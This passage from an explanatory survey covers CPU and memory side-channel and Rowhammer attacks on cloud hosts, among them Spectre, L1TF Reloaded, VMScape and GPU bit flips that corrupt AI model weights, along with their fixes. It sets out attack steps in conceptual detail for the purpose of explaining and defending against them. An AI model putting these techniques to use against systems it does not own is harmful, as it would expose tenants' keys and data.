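The hospital's risk depended on the kind of hosting it had rented. Cheaper services often separate customers with containers, groups of programs that share one kernel. A program in one container could use Meltdown to read the memory of all the others on the host. Full virtual machines were safer because a guest's own page tables lead only to the memory the hypervisor has given it, so the original form of Meltdown shows the neighbour only its own guest's memory. According to the paper's abstract, the attack can read the memory of other virtual machines in the cloud, but the cases the paper describes are containers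 and an older mode of the Xen hypervisor in which guests are not fully virtualised. L1TF, a later relative of Meltdown, did cross the boundary between full virtual machines.

Lipp and colleagues couldn't get Meltdown to work on AMD processors or on most of the ARM designs they tried. The experiment with page 84 worked on these chips too, so the chips also run instructions past a fault. Presumably they check permission before passing the data to those instructions, but the researchers couldn't confirm this because the designs are secret.

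### Spectre variant 1: running past a bounds check

Spectre uses instructions in the victim's program instead of the attacker's. Kocher and colleagues explain the first variant with a function that takes a number x from someone it doesn't trust. The function might belong to the kernel or to an encryption library. It uses two arrays, and it does the following:

if x < length of array1, read array2 at position 256 × array1[x]

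The comparison is a bounds check, and it makes the code correct. Without it, a caller could pass a large x and make the function read far beyond the end of array1.

Suppose array1 has 16 one-byte entries and starts at address 10,000, and there is a secret byte at address 14,500. The attacker first calls the function several times with valid values of x, so that the branch predictor learns to predict that the check will pass. Then the attacker calls it with x = 4,500. If the length of array1 isn't in the cache, the processor has to wait for main memory before it can do the comparison. Meanwhile it follows the prediction, adds 4,500 to 10,000 and reads the secret byte. If the byte is 75, the processor then requests position 256 × 75 = 19,200 in array2. When the length arrives, the check fails and the processor restores its registers, but the line at position 19,200 stays in the cache.

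An attacker who can read array2 finds the cached line by timing a read for each of the 256 possible byte values. An attacker who can't may use Prime+Probe, or call the function again with a valid x and time the call. If the value in array1 at that x matches the secret byte, 75 in this example, the function reads the cached line and tends to finish sooner.

The permission bits are irrelevant here because the victim's program is allowed to read its own secret, so the processor never has a reason to raise a fault. The attack gets past a comparison in software, but only during work that the processor later cancels. This work can go on for a long time. On a laptop with an Intel Haswell processor, the attack still succeeded with 188 simple instructions between the comparison and the read.

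Kocher and colleagues' demonstration program read about 10 kilobytes a second on that laptop. They also wrote a version in JavaScript, the language of web pages, that read private data from the memory of the browser process running it. JavaScript has no flush instruction, so they removed data from the cache by reading about 2,000 other addresses. Because Chrome had made its clock less precise to hinder timing attacks, they made their own from a second thread that did nothing but count.

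Variant 1 only works if the victim's program contains a suitable piece of code and runs it on numbers the attacker supplies. Horn had not found any such code he could exploit in existing software. To attack the Linux kernel, he used eBPF, a feature that lets users load small programs into the kernel after the kernel checks that they are safe. He loaded programs that looked harmless but contained the code he needed, and read kernel memory at about 2,000 bytes a second. The early evidence for variant 1 was therefore strongest for systems that run an outsider's code inside a trusted program, as browsers do and as Linux did with eBPF. It was weaker for a victim like the hospital's database, which accepts data from outsiders but not programs.

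### Spectre variant 2: training the predictor

A program may read the address of the next function from memory and jump to it. This is called an indirect branch, and it can have many possible destinations. While the processor waits for the address, it uses a prediction from the branch target buffer, a table of where recent branches went.

To save space, this table identifies a branch by only some of the bits of its address, and on the processors that Kocher and colleagues tested, it didn't record which program the branch belonged to. An attacker can therefore create entries that the processor will use for another program's branches. The attacker's program repeatedly makes jumps that the predictor can't distinguish from a branch in the victim's program, always to an address the attacker has chosen. When the victim reaches its own branch, the processor predicts that address and runs the victim's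 code there until the true destination is known.

The attacker can use any code that the victim's program already has in memory, including its libraries, but can't insert new code this way. A useful fragment is called a gadget. In Kocher and colleagues' demonstration on Windows, the gadget was two consecutive instructions in a standard system library. The first reads memory at an address that depends on one register, and the second uses the result to read another address, which leaves a trace in the cache. The attacker must control the values in two registers at the moment of the branch. In the test victim, both registers held data from an input file, although the researchers had made no special effort to arrange this. However, they had written the victim themselves, and they didn't test attacks on the Windows kernel.

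Horn used variant 2 to attack KVM, a hypervisor built into the Linux kernel. His program ran inside a guest and read the memory of the host's kernel. Understanding the predictor took considerable work. His first attempts to redirect a branch succeeded less than 1% of the time, because the processor, an Intel Haswell Xeon, also takes account of the last 29 branches taken before an indirect call. In a test between two programs that reached the call by the same series of branches, the success rate rose above 99%.

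The guest first inferred where the host's kernel was in memory from traces that the kernel's branches had left in the predictor. It also had to find the address at which the host could reach one of the guest's pages. Then it redirected an indirect call that the kernel makes soon after a guest hands over control, when several registers still contain values set by the guest. The false destination was the kernel's interpreter for eBPF programs. A guest has no legitimate way to call this interpreter, but the attack could use it because it was part of the kernel's code. The interpreter transiently ran instructions that the guest had placed in its own page. These instructions read a secret from the host's memory and loaded a line of the guest's page. The guest then timed access to that line.

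This was possible without deduplication because the host's kernel maps nearly all physical memory, including memory assigned to guests, so the guest and the host already shared the page. For the same reason, the host's kernel could have read the hospital's data, and so could an attacker who controlled what that kernel read.

Horn's program read about 1,500 bytes a second after 10 to 30 minutes of preparation on a machine with 64 GiB of memory. Copying all the memory at that rate would take almost a year and a half, but a 256-bit key takes about 0.02 seconds once the attacker knows where it is. The program needed administrator rights inside the guest, which cloud customers normally have in their own virtual machines. It was written for one version of the Debian Linux kernel, already outdated by then, so only attackers who could adapt it to a provider's system could have used it there.

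### Two different failures

| Attack | What the researchers read | Rate per second |
|---|---|---|
| Meltdown | kernel memory in the first-level cache | 552 KB |
| Meltdown | kernel memory in the last-level cache | 12.4 KB |
| Meltdown | kernel memory not in any cache | 3.2 KB |
| Spectre variant 1 | memory of the same process | about 10 KB |
| Spectre variant 1 | Linux kernel memory | about 2 KB |
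| Spectre variant 2 | host kernel memory, from a KVM guest | about 1.5 KB |

Meltdown bypasses a permission check that the processor itself is supposed to enforce. The hardware fix is to stop the processor from passing on data that the program has no permission to read, but Lipp and colleagues worried that waiting for the check would slow down every memory access. They suggested giving the kernel one half of the address range and programs the other, so that the processor could recognise a forbidden read from the address alone. Intel corrected the flaw in later chips.

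Spectre has no such repair, because it relies on things the processor is meant to do, which are to predict branches from past behaviour and to let a program read its own memory. *Speculative Buffer Overflows* (2018) describes running ahead past conditional branches as the most important optimisation in processors of this kind, so designers can't simply remove it. The paper also showed that a transient instruction can write beyond the end of an array, and that later transient instructions may act on the false value. Processors also make guesses about data, such as whether two instructions refer to the same address, and *SoK* (2021), a survey of software defences against Spectre, includes attacks that exploit wrong guesses of this kind. A defence against one kind of guess may not protect against the others.

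### Discovery and disclosure

Horn reported the problem to Intel, AMD and ARM on 1 June 2017. Other researchers then found Meltdown and Spectre independently and reported them before the flaws became public. Kocher and colleagues reported their results before learning that they partly overlapped with Project Zero's. In July 2017 Anders Fogh, a security researcher, described in a blog post how a program might read kernel memory in the time before the processor raises the fault. He tried it and got no data, so he published it as a negative result. Horn's account of Meltdown mostly refers readers to that post, and Fogh later co-wrote the Meltdown paper.

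The companies and researchers kept the flaws secret for about half a year while they prepared repairs, but the secret came out slightly early. On 3 January 2018 Machek (2018), in *KAISER, fun with the CPUs*, told the Linux kernel mailing list that probably half its readers already knew about the flaws, and that others might have noticed something odd with Intel processors in the previous few days. He linked to Horn's account, by then public. The next day Turner (2018), in *Retpoline*, apologised to the same list for the confusion and blamed "unscheduled advances in the disclosure".

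Machek called the flaws "CPU bugs, not kernel bugs". Intel disagreed, writing in a statement that Horn published that the attacks didn't mean a processor was "working outside its intended functional specification". ARM likewise described speculation as working as intended.

The manufacturers had a point, because a processor's specification defines the results a program must get, and both attacks leave those results correct. Intel had even warned programmers in its manuals that the processor may load data speculatively, before it has resolved earlier branches, and that the cache may therefore contain data the program never accessed in normal execution. The manuals treated this as a performance matter. No rule prohibited a cancelled instruction from leaving behind traces that depend on a secret.

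Operating systems relied on the permission bit to keep programs out of kernel memory, and according to Lipp and colleagues, manufacturers recommended this use. A processor could therefore meet its specification without providing the isolation its customers relied on. Kocher and colleagues concluded that lasting solutions would need changes to the specifications as well as the chips, so that hardware designers and programmers agree on what a processor may leak.

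### The first repairs

Operating systems could stop Meltdown without new hardware by keeping two sets of page tables for each program. While the program runs, the processor uses a set that maps only the program's memory and the few kernel pages needed to switch to and from the kernel. When the kernel takes control, the processor uses the full set. If the program tries to read other kernel memory, the processor finds no translation, so it has no physical address from which to fetch the secret.

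Researchers, some of whom later worked on the Meltdown paper, had proposed this change in 2017, under the name KAISER, to hide the kernel's location from side channels. It turned out to block Meltdown too. Linux adopted it as kernel page-table isolation, and Microsoft and Apple built their own versions. Lipp and colleagues confirmed that it stopped their attack on Linux, except against the few kernel pages that remain mapped. These pages hold no passwords or keys, but they may contain addresses that reveal where the rest of the kernel is. Switching page tables takes time, especially for programs that call the kernel often.

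Separate page tables don't stop Spectre, since the victim's program must be able to reach its own data. For variant 1, programmers can follow a bounds check with a speculation barrier, an instruction that makes the processor finish the check before it runs anything further. They can also calculate a safe value from x without a branch, so that even a transient read stays inside the array. Both methods work, but someone has to find every check that needs one, and a missed check leaves the program open to attack. Putting a barrier after every branch would give up most of the benefit of speculation.

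For variant 2, Google's engineers first considered turning off the vulnerable processor features. ITPro Today's *Google technique offers Spectre vulnerability fix no performance loss* reports that turning them off slowed many applications considerably. It also made performance erratic, because one application's speed could depend on what others were doing on the same core.

They chose a method called a retpoline instead. Turner's *Retpoline* explains that many processors predict function returns with a separate predictor, which takes priority over the one that attackers can train. A function return jumps to an address that the program stored earlier, so a compiler can replace an indirect branch with a return. The new code first stores the address of a harmless loop, which the return predictor remembers. It then overwrites the stored address with the real destination and executes a return.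 If the processor runs ahead before it has read the stored address, it enters the loop and does nothing useful to the attacker. Once it has read the address, it jumps to the real destination.

Retpolines protect only code rebuilt to include them, although programmers don't have to rewrite it. They also depend on how each chip makes predictions. Intel's *Retpoline* notes that some models need an update to their microcode, the processor's internal software, to make this behaviour predictable enough.

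Microcode updates also gave operating systems and hypervisors a way to flush the branch predictor. If the hypervisor does this before it switches from the neighbour's virtual machine to the hospital's, none of the neighbour's training carries over. The flush doesn't help if the two run on one core at the same time, since one program can then train the predictor for the other, as Kocher and colleagues found. It also doesn't stop an attacker who trains the predictor by calling the victim's own code, as in variant 1. System software has to flush or otherwise separate the predictor's entries whenever control passes between parties that don't trust each other. This includes switches between a guest and the different parts of the hypervisor, one of which was unprotected and was later exploited by the VMScape attack.

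## Why do virtual machines still leak to each other after years of fixes?

The January 2018 fixes closed the routes that the first attacks used. Full virtual machines had looked fairly safe from Meltdown, but in August 2018 researchers published L1 Terminal Fault (L1TF), also called Foreshadow. It lets a guest read data at any physical address on the host if a copy is in the first-level cache of the core the guest is running on.

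### L1 Terminal Fault

Every page table entry has a bit that records whether the page is present in memory. If the bit is off, the processor should stop translating the address and raise a fault. Intel processors up to the Coffee Lake generation do stop, but they also use the physical address in the invalid entry to search the first-level data cache. If the data is there, the processor passes it to transient instructions, which can leave a trace of it in the cache, as in Meltdown.

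In a virtual machine, the fault also ends the translation before the processor consults the hypervisor's tables. The processor then treats the address in the guest's page table as a real address on the host, even though the hypervisor's tables are correct. A hostile tenant controls its own guest's page tables, so it can write any address into an entry, mark the page as absent and try to read it.

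Kernel page-table isolation, the repair for Meltdown, doesn't help here, because the attacker supplies the physical address.

The first-level cache is small and belongs to a single core, so the neighbour can read the hospital's data only if that core has recently used it. This happens when the hospital's virtual machine runs on the core first and leaves data behind, or when both virtual machines run on it at once.

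### Two tenants on one core

Hyperthreading, Intel's name for simultaneous multithreading, makes a core's two threads look like separate processors to the operating system. Cloud providers commonly sell each thread as one virtual processor. If the hospital has one thread of a core and its neighbour has the other, the neighbour could use L1TF to read anything the hospital loads into the first-level cache.

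Three attacks published in 2019, RIDL, Fallout and ZombieLoad, made the problem worse. They read from small buffers that hold data moving between the core and its caches. When a read fails in certain ways, the processor may transiently pass on whatever an earlier access left in such a buffer. The attacker can't choose an address, so they must sample the data many times and pick out the interesting parts. Some of the data may come from the other thread on the same core. Fallout worked even on processors that Intel had already fixed against Meltdown. Chartre and Wilk write in *Address Space Isolation* that these attacks showed that hyperthreads share more low-level resources than L1TF alone had exposed.

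Clearing the caches and buffers between tenants removes what the last tenant left behind, but it can't protect two tenants that run at the same time. *Address Space Isolation* (Chartre and Weisse, 2020) describes turning hyperthreading off as the most complete and reliable remedy, though it significantly reduces performance and capacity. The usual compromise is core scheduling, where the hypervisor lets two guests use the same core at once only if they trust each other, which in practice means that both of the core's threads go to one tenant.

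The hypervisor itself remains a problem. While one of the neighbour's threads runs guest code, the other may have handed control to the hypervisor, which then loads its own data into the shared cache. Strict core scheduling prevents this by stopping the second thread whenever the hypervisor runs on the first, which is slow. Hertogh, Quakkelaar and colleagues, in *Rain*, set out what a hostile guest can still read through L1TF, apart from its own data, under each combination of measures:

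| When the hypervisor flushes the first-level cache | Any guests share a core | Core scheduling | Strict core scheduling, or no hyperthreading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | host and other guests | host and other guests | host and other guests |
| Only after running code that developers have not checked | host and other guests | host | host data used by the checked code |
| Before every return to a guest | host and other guests | host | neither |

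Google and Amazon both used the option in the middle row with ordinary core scheduling on their older Intel servers. This left the host's data exposed for brief periods, but Linux developers doubted that anyone could exploit this in practice.

### Retbleed and Downfall

Some fixes relied on assumptions about the processor that turned out to be wrong. Retpolines rely on the separate predictor for function returns, which stores only a limited number of return addresses. On some Intel processors, a long series of returns uses these up, and the processor then predicts returns from the branch target buffer instead, which attackers can train. On some AMD processors, attackers could cause the same switch without using up the addresses. Wikner and Razavi used these weaknesses in Retbleed (2022) to read Linux kernel memory from an ordinary program, even though the kernel had retpolines. They measured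 a slowdown of 14% with the AMD fix and 39% with the Intel fix.

Downfall (2023), by Moghimi, exploited a part of the processor that the earlier repairs hadn't touched. Intel's "gather" instruction collects values from scattered addresses into a vector register, which holds several numbers side by side. To do this quickly, the processor uses an internal buffer that the two threads of a core share, and transient instructions could receive old contents of that buffer. The hospital's encryption library is exposed because it follows good practice and uses the hardware AES instructions, which keep their keys in the same vector registers. Intel's microcode update blocks the leak, but Intel warned that it could slow some workloads by up to 50%. Programs that seldom use gather slow down much less.

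### VMScape

VMScape (2025) is a form of Spectre variant 2, the attack that trains the branch predictor. TechRadar's *New Spectre-based CPU vulnerability allows guests to steal sensitive data* names Graf, Rüegge, Hajiabadi and Razavi of ETH Zurich as VMScape's discoverers. On many Linux hosts, the hypervisor includes both KVM and QEMU, an ordinary program on the host that imitates devices such as disks. Processor makers had added hardware to keep a guest from influencing predictions in the host's kernel, but the researchers found that a guest could still influence predictions in QEMU.

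Linux protected ordinary programs by flushing the predictor when the processor switched from one program to another. *VMSCAPE*, in the Linux kernel documentation, explains that this defence missed QEMU because QEMU can start running after its guest without such a switch. Linux therefore did not flush the predictor, and QEMU ran with whatever predictions the guest had trained. QEMU also has the guest's memory in its own address space. If QEMU's transient instructions read a secret and use it to choose which line of that memory to access, the guest can identify the line by timing.

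The researchers read QEMU's memory at 32 bytes a second on an AMD Zen 4 processor and recovered a disk encryption key, according to their abstract in Semiconductor Engineering's *New Spectre Branch Target Injection, Spectre-BTI, Attack Primitives On CPUs (ETH Zurich)*. The whole attack took up to 1,092 seconds, about 18 minutes, according to an account quoted in SecurityWeek's *VMScape*. A 32-byte key takes about one second to read at that rate, so nearly all the time must have been spent preparing the attack and finding the key. Daily Security Review's *VMScape Attack Bypasses Hypervisor Isolation on AMD and Intel CPUs* reports that 98.7% of the bytes were correct but that the full attack succeeded only 43% of the time, which may not matter to an attacker who can try again.

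Kaspersky, a security company, considers VMScape more realistic than earlier research on virtual machines, which assumed that the attacker already had malicious software on the host. VMScape needs only a guest, and it worked on unmodified software in its default configuration. Its reach is narrower than "breaking cloud isolation" suggests, because a Linux host normally runs a separate QEMU process for each guest. The neighbour would read secrets that the provider's software holds on the neighbour's behalf, while the hospital's memory is in a different process. The Linux developers also warn that a program without special rights could attack its own guest's kernel through QEMU.

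The researchers demonstrated the flaw on AMD's Zen 1 to Zen 5 processors, including AMD's newest at the time, and on Intel's Coffee Lake. The Linux kernel documentation also lists other Intel models, including Alder Lake and later ones with a related weakness, and Zen-like processors from the Chinese maker Hygon. Kaspersky notes that newer Intel processors stop the attack in its current form, so the documentation presumably lists them as a precaution.

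The repair flushes the predictor after a guest has run and before QEMU next runs, but Linux skips the flush if the guest resumes first. Linux Adictos' *VMScape Spectre-BTI* reports a typical slowdown of about 1%. A guest that mostly does calculations rarely uses QEMU and should slow down very little, while one that relies heavily on emulated devices presumably slows down more. If hyperthreading is on, complete protection also requires a processor setting that keeps the two threads' predictions separate.

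Intel described VMScape as a gap in how Linux had applied existing advice. Intel's *More Information on VMSCAPE* (2025) says that available measures are enough, and recommends different ones for three groups of processors because a full flush isn't always the fastest option. That describes the repair fairly, but it also means that the tool for preventing VMScape had existed for years and nobody had noticed that this change of control needed it.

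### L1TF Reloaded

L1TF Reloaded, an attack developed by a group at the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam, targets another tenant's data. Core scheduling still leaves the hypervisor's data exposed in the shared first-level cache, and the attack exploits this. The researchers found a way to make the hypervisor access any data they chose. Ordinarily the exposure is of little use, because the hypervisor seldom accesses anything secret while it handles a guest's request.

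They used half of a Spectre variant 1 gadget, namely the bounds check and the read that follows it, without the second read that leaves the trace. Programmers had worked to remove full gadgets from hypervisors. The half seemed harmless, since it brings a secret into the cache without revealing it, and such code is everywhere. L1TF supplies the missing half:

1. The attacker rents a virtual machine with two virtual processors, which core scheduling places on the two threads of one core.
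2. One thread calls a hypervisor function with a number far outside the array's range. The processor predicts that the check will pass and transiently loads a secret from the host's memory into the first-level cache.
3. The other thread reads the secret from the cache with L1TF before anything can flush it.

Core scheduling, a defence against L1TF, thus gives the attacker exactly the arrangement of threads that the attack needs.

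In 2020, Google tried to remove all the half-gadgets it could find in KVM. Hertogh and colleagues later found a usable one there after a few hours of reading the code. On a mostly idle machine, another check in the same function blocked the gadget 99.9% of the time, but the attack still worked.

The attack read only about one byte a second. At that speed, reading a gigabyte would take more than 30 years, and a server has hundreds of gigabytes of memory, so the attacker has to know where to look. The researchers followed pointers, which are addresses stored in memory that lead from one data structure to the next. They started with a structure describing their own virtual machine, then found the host's list of running programs, the victim's virtual machine and its page tables, and finally the memory of the victim's web server, Nginx. They did not know the exact version of the provider's kernel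 and had no prior information about the victim.

Many of the bytes they read were wrong, and one wrong pointer would have sent them to the wrong place, so they checked their position every few steps. For instance, if one structure pointed to the next, they checked that the next pointed back. They could also check the final key, because it consists of two large primes and a misread number is almost never prime.

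On Google's cloud, 25 of 28 attempts recovered the server's complete private key, in 14.2 hours on average. Finding the physical address of the hypervisor's array took 10.9 of those hours, though individual attempts ranged from half an hour to three days. Reading the key took 0.4 hours. The researchers then added noise by running virtual machines that overloaded the caches, disks and network, and by sending the victim's web server 100 requests a second. All ten attempts still succeeded, in 15.2 hours on average, so noise was a poor defence, as it was against the cache attack on Google Cloud Run.

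The researchers attacked only their own virtual machines, on entire hosts they had rented with the companies' permission. Google and Amazon confirmed that shared hosts have the same hardware and software. The experiment did not include getting onto a chosen victim's server, but an attacker who will accept any victim can skip that step, because the attack lists whoever else is on the host.

### Why Amazon's guests were safe

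The attack started at least as well on Amazon's servers as on Google's. Both had the same generation of processor, the same half-gadget in the hypervisor, and the same cache flushing and core scheduling. At one byte a second, the attack read about 95% of bytes correctly on Amazon's machines and about 50% on Google's, which had an extra defence that Google hasn't described publicly. Yet the researchers read the victim's key on Google's cloud but no memory belonging to other guests on Amazon's.

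The difference was that Google's host kernel, like ordinary Linux, mapped all physical memory into its address space, including the guests' memory, while Amazon had removed the guests' memory from this map. L1TF can read any physical address, but only if the data is already in the cache, and an attacker can't trick a hypervisor into loading memory it hasn't mapped.

The attack still read the host kernel's own data on Amazon's system and revealed that the two victim machines existed. According to Hertogh, Raymakers and colleagues (2025), in *Vulnerability Disclosure Report*, Amazon had also removed the hypervisor's records about a victim from the main map, but the researchers found and read them in another part of the address space. Saidi, in *Amazon EC2 defenses against L1TF Reloaded*, stated for Amazon that guest data on its current system was not at risk. The experiment supports this for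 guests' main memory, but the researchers did not establish whether scraps of guest data remain in places such as the kernel's temporary storage or the input and output buffers. They urged Amazon to publish exactly what it removes.

Neither company's monitoring detected the attacks, which had run for months, even though Google had watched for some kinds of L1TF attack since 2018. Google paid a reward of more than $150,000, the largest its cloud programme had given. CyberScoop's *Researchers determine old vulnerabilities pose real-world threat to sensitive data* (2025) reports that Amazon had sponsored part of the research, which could have biased the findings in its favour. But both companies reproduced the results with the researchers' code.

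### What cloud operators changed

Amazon's policy on sharing cores is the most fully documented. According to Amazon Web Services' *The EC2 approach to preventing side-channels*, a standard virtual machine has exclusive use of its cores for as long as it runs. Cheaper "burstable" machines may take turns on a core but never use it at the same time, and the hypervisor clears what the previous tenant left behind at each switch. This rules out direct attacks through first-level caches. It also rules them out through second-level caches, except on one older type of machine where cores share that cache.

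Virtual machines of some sizes still share the last-level cache, which Prime+Probe can attack from another core. Customers can avoid this by renting a machine large enough to fill a whole section of the processor, or by paying for a host with no other customers. The hospital could do either, but it would lose much of the saving that led it to choose a shared server.

Google had long known that its defences were a compromise. In *Address Space Isolation*, Weisse, Shahid and colleagues told other Linux developers that existing measures against such attacks were either slow or incomplete. They proposed that the hypervisor normally run with page tables that leave out anything sensitive. When it needs sensitive data, it would switch to the full set and apply the slow protections, such as flushing, only around that switch. This limits the slowdown because most requests from a guest never need the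 full set. The difficulty is deciding what counts as sensitive. In September 2024, Jackman was still discussing, in *Address Space Isolation*, how to get the change accepted into the standard Linux kernel. After L1TF Reloaded, Google deployed address space isolation on its vulnerable processors. Google and Amazon also installed a small patch that removes the half-gadget.

A more thorough design, Quarantine, runs the hypervisor and the guests on different cores, so they never share a first-level cache. It would protect the host's data as well as the guests'. A cloud server runs many virtual machines, but Hertogh and colleagues point out that Quarantine's performance with more than one is unknown.

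### Too many hidden structures, or a bounded risk?

Some of these leaks may recur because each fix covers a single structure and a processor has many, most of them undocumented. This explanation fits the 2019 attacks and Downfall well, since few people outside Intel knew about the buffers involved. It also fits a leak that researchers found in AMD processors in 2025 with a tool that tests isolation automatically. But it doesn't fit the two 2025 attacks that matter most for virtual machines. VMScape exploited the branch predictor, and L1TF Reloaded exploited the first-level cache and a bounds check, all of which researchers in the field had known about since 2018.

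In those cases, the fixes blocked particular routes to a structure but left other routes open. VUSec, the Amsterdam group, calls these spot mitigations. Even perfectly separating every tenant's predictions might not be enough. In VUSec's *Training Solo*, another attack from 2025, the victim's own branches train the predictor, so predictions don't have to cross from one program to another. One of the flaws behind it also bypassed the predictor flush on some Intel processors until Intel fixed the flush.

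The other explanation, which has some merit, is that the danger is limited and the patches have kept up with it. Newer Intel processors have L1TF fixed in hardware, the fix for VMScape slows machines only slightly, and the attacks take expert work and read only a few bytes a second. The Amsterdam researchers said that ordinary users have little to fear, but they thought clouds were different because providers run strangers' programs on shared machines and keep old processors in service for a long time. Judging by the two companies' public lists, 4 of Amazon's 10 Intel-based general-purpose machine types and 4 of Google's 20 might run on processors vulnerable to L1TF.

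Patches kept pace with the attacks that people had carried out, but not with all the attacks that researchers had described. After L1TF became public, Google told customers of one of its services that the infrastructure separating them was "protected against known attacks". But in 2019 other researchers had described how to combine L1TF with half-gadgets in the Xen hypervisor, and one of them had built a demonstration on Linux with a gadget he added himself. Six years later, somebody tried the combination on a commercial cloud, and it worked.

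The attack is too slow to steal bulk data but can still steal keys, and with the hospital's private key an attacker could impersonate its web server. The best evidence about remedies comes from comparing Google and Amazon, which had so much else in common. Google's additional L1TF defence made the attack less accurate but didn't stop it. Amazon was protected, even though the gadget was present, because it had put guests' memory out of the hypervisor's reach before anyone knew which gadget an attacker would use.

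## How can a program change memory it is not allowed to write?

The attacks described so far let the neighbour read the hospital's data. Rowhammer also lets the neighbour change data, by repeatedly activating rows of its own memory until bits flip in nearby rows.

### A race against refresh

A DRAM chip contains several banks, each with its own rows and row buffer. Activating a row brings its contents into the buffer and makes the cells in nearby rows lose a little charge. This is normally harmless because the chip refreshes every row before the loss can flip a bit. But if a cell loses too much charge between two refreshes, its bit flips, and the next refresh writes the wrong value back.

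The attacker therefore has to fit enough activations into one refresh period. If the period is 64 milliseconds and activations in one bank are about 50 nanoseconds apart, the limit is

0.064 s / 0.00000005 s = 1,280,000 activations

*Flipping Bits in Memory Without Accessing Them* (Kim, Daly and colleagues, 2014) reported that in DDR3, a common type of main memory at the time, the most sensitive cells flipped after about 139,000 activations. A program that alternates between two rows can activate each of them 640,000 times in one refresh period, more than four times as many as needed. Chips have become more vulnerable since then as their cells have shrunk. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) cites thresholds of about 10,000 activations for DDR4, DDR3's successor, and 4,800 for LPDDR4, a low-power type used in phones.

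Ordinary programs seldom activate a row this often, because most of their reads come from the cache. The attacker's program has to remove its data from the cache after each read, as in Flush+Reload. It also has to alternate between rows of the same bank, since reading a row that is already in the buffer doesn't activate it again. The attacker can find suitable addresses by timing reads. Alternating between two addresses is slower if they are in different rows of the same bank, because the bank must close one row before it opens the other.

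Small differences between cells determine which bits flip, so the attacker can't choose them. But a cell that has flipped once will often flip again when hammered the same way. Attackers therefore hammer their own memory first, note where bits flip, and then try to get something valuable stored there.

### From one bit to all of memory

In 2015, Seaborn and Dullien of Google's Project Zero used Rowhammer to give an ordinary program kernel privileges. Such attacks target page tables. Suppose an entry in the attacker's page table points to physical page 5,000, and the bit worth 1,024 in that number flips from 0 to 1, so that the entry now points to page 6,024. If that page holds another of the attacker's page tables, the attacker can write to the table as if it were ordinary data and give itself access to any page in the machine.

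To make such a hit likely, the program fills memory with page tables. It does this by mapping a single page of data at a huge number of addresses. The data takes up almost no space, but the operating system has to create a page table entry for each address.

Flip Feng Shui (2016) attacked one virtual machine from another by exploiting deduplication, the merging of identical pages. The attacker guesses the contents of a page in the victim's memory, such as one that holds a public key, and writes an identical page to memory that contains a weak cell. If the hypervisor merges the two pages and keeps the attacker's copy, part of the victim's key is stored in that cell. Neither guest can write to the shared page, but the attacker can hammer the rows next to it to flip the bit. An RSA public key contains the product of two large primes. Flipping one of its bits usually makes that number much easier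 to factor, so the attacker can work out a matching private key.

Providers that turned off deduplication between tenants to prevent Flush+Reload also blocked this method, but they did not stop bits from flipping in rows next to another tenant's.

### Defences inside the memory chip

Manufacturers responded with target row refresh, which is common in DDR4 and later memory. The chip monitors which rows a program activates unusually often and refreshes their neighbours early. However, it can track only a few rows at a time, and manufacturers don't publish how it selects them.

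TRRespass (2020) overwhelmed this tracking by hammering many rows at once, most of them decoys. The chip protected the decoys' neighbours but failed to track the rows that mattered. Blacksmith (2022) activated the important rows more often than the decoys, exploiting the fact that the chip records activations only at certain moments. It produced up to 550,000 flips per gigabyte of DDR4. Phoenix (2025) extended the attack to DDR5, the next generation, whose chips also have built-in error correction. A pattern that evades the tracker has to stay synchronised with the chip's refreshes, and Phoenix could resynchronise when it fell out of step.

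The memory industry has since standardised a more thorough method, per-row activation counting, in which the chip keeps a separate count for every row, so decoys can't displace another row's count. In 2025 Lin and colleagues knew of no commercial system that had adopted it.

### The first flips on an NVIDIA card

Gaming and workstation GPUs usually have a type of DRAM called GDDR. The larger GPUs that data centres use for AI mostly have HBM, which stacks layers of DRAM. The GPUHammer researchers at the University of Toronto were the first to flip bits in the memory of a separate graphics card. They used an NVIDIA RTX A6000, a workstation card with 48 GB of GDDR6 that cloud providers also rent out.

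A read from the card's memory takes about 300 nanoseconds, around four times as long as on an ordinary processor, so a single thread managed only about 90,000 activations in 32 milliseconds. The researchers therefore ran many threads at once, which GPUs are designed to do. While one group of threads waited for its data, others sent requests. Eight groups reached about 620,000 activations, close to the limit of roughly 700,000.

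The attack also had to get past a form of target row refresh. Bits flipped only when it hammered 17 or more rows, so the chip apparently tracks 16 rows per bank. The final attack used 24 rows. The chip refreshes part of its memory every 1.407 microseconds and takes about 16,000 of these steps, or 23 milliseconds, to refresh all of it. Each step leaves time for 24 activations, one per row, so each row gets about 16,000 activations before its neighbours are due for a refresh, which is more than the 12,300 or so needed to flip the most sensitive cell on the card.

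With such a narrow margin, the researchers spent 30 hours on each of four banks and found only eight flipped bits. They found none on an A100, which has HBM, or on a laptop RTX 3080 with GDDR6.

Eight bits were still enough to ruin an AI model. A neural network's behaviour depends on its weights, numbers that many models store in 16 bits each. Five of those bits hold an exponent, which sets the size of the number, and the highest exponent bit is worth 16. If it flips from 0 to 1, the weight normally grows by a factor of

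2¹⁶ = 65,536

A weight of 0.01 becomes about 655. This bit is 0 in every weight smaller than 2, so almost any weight will do.

In the experiment, attacker and victim took turns on the card. The victim used a popular memory manager that immediately reuses freed memory, so the attacker released the block with the weak bit just before the victim requested space, so that the victim would receive it. The researchers tried four of the eight flips on five image-recognition models, with up to 50 placements per model. Two of the flips hit the highest exponent bit and reduced the accuracy of one model, ResNet50, from 80% to below 0.1%. The other two hit less important bits and had almost no effect. The attack did not work on models with 32-bit weights because none of the flips fell in the right place.

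A hospital using the damaged model would keep getting answers from it, but nearly all of them would be wrong. The hospital could detect the damage by testing the model on images with known answers. Reloading the weights would repair the model until the next attack.

In a July 2025 notice, NVIDIA recommended turning on ECC, according to TechRepublic's *NVIDIA Issues Advisory After Demo of First Rowhammer Attack on GPUs*. ECC stores extra bits that let the hardware repair a single flipped bit. It would have stopped GPUHammer, but on the A6000 it used about 6% of the memory and slowed AI programs by 3% to 10%. Cards of this kind normally come with ECC turned off, and the Toronto group later found two cloud providers that rented them that way.

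### GPUBreach: taking over the GPU's page tables

GPUHammer could corrupt data but not steal it. *GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) targeted the GPU's own page tables, which are stored in the same memory as users' data, again on an A6000 with ECC off.

Earlier attackers could simply flood memory with page tables, but on the GPU this crashed the program after a few megabytes. The researchers had to place the tables precisely. They found that NVIDIA's driver keeps page tables in regions of 2 MB. The first region is far from users' data, but when it fills up, the driver takes the next one from the same pool as everyone's data. The attack has four stages:

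1. The attacker fills the GPU's memory and then keeps adding small pages, which use up page table entries quickly. With the memory full, each new page table region forces another page out to the host. The resulting delay tells the attacker when the driver has created a region.
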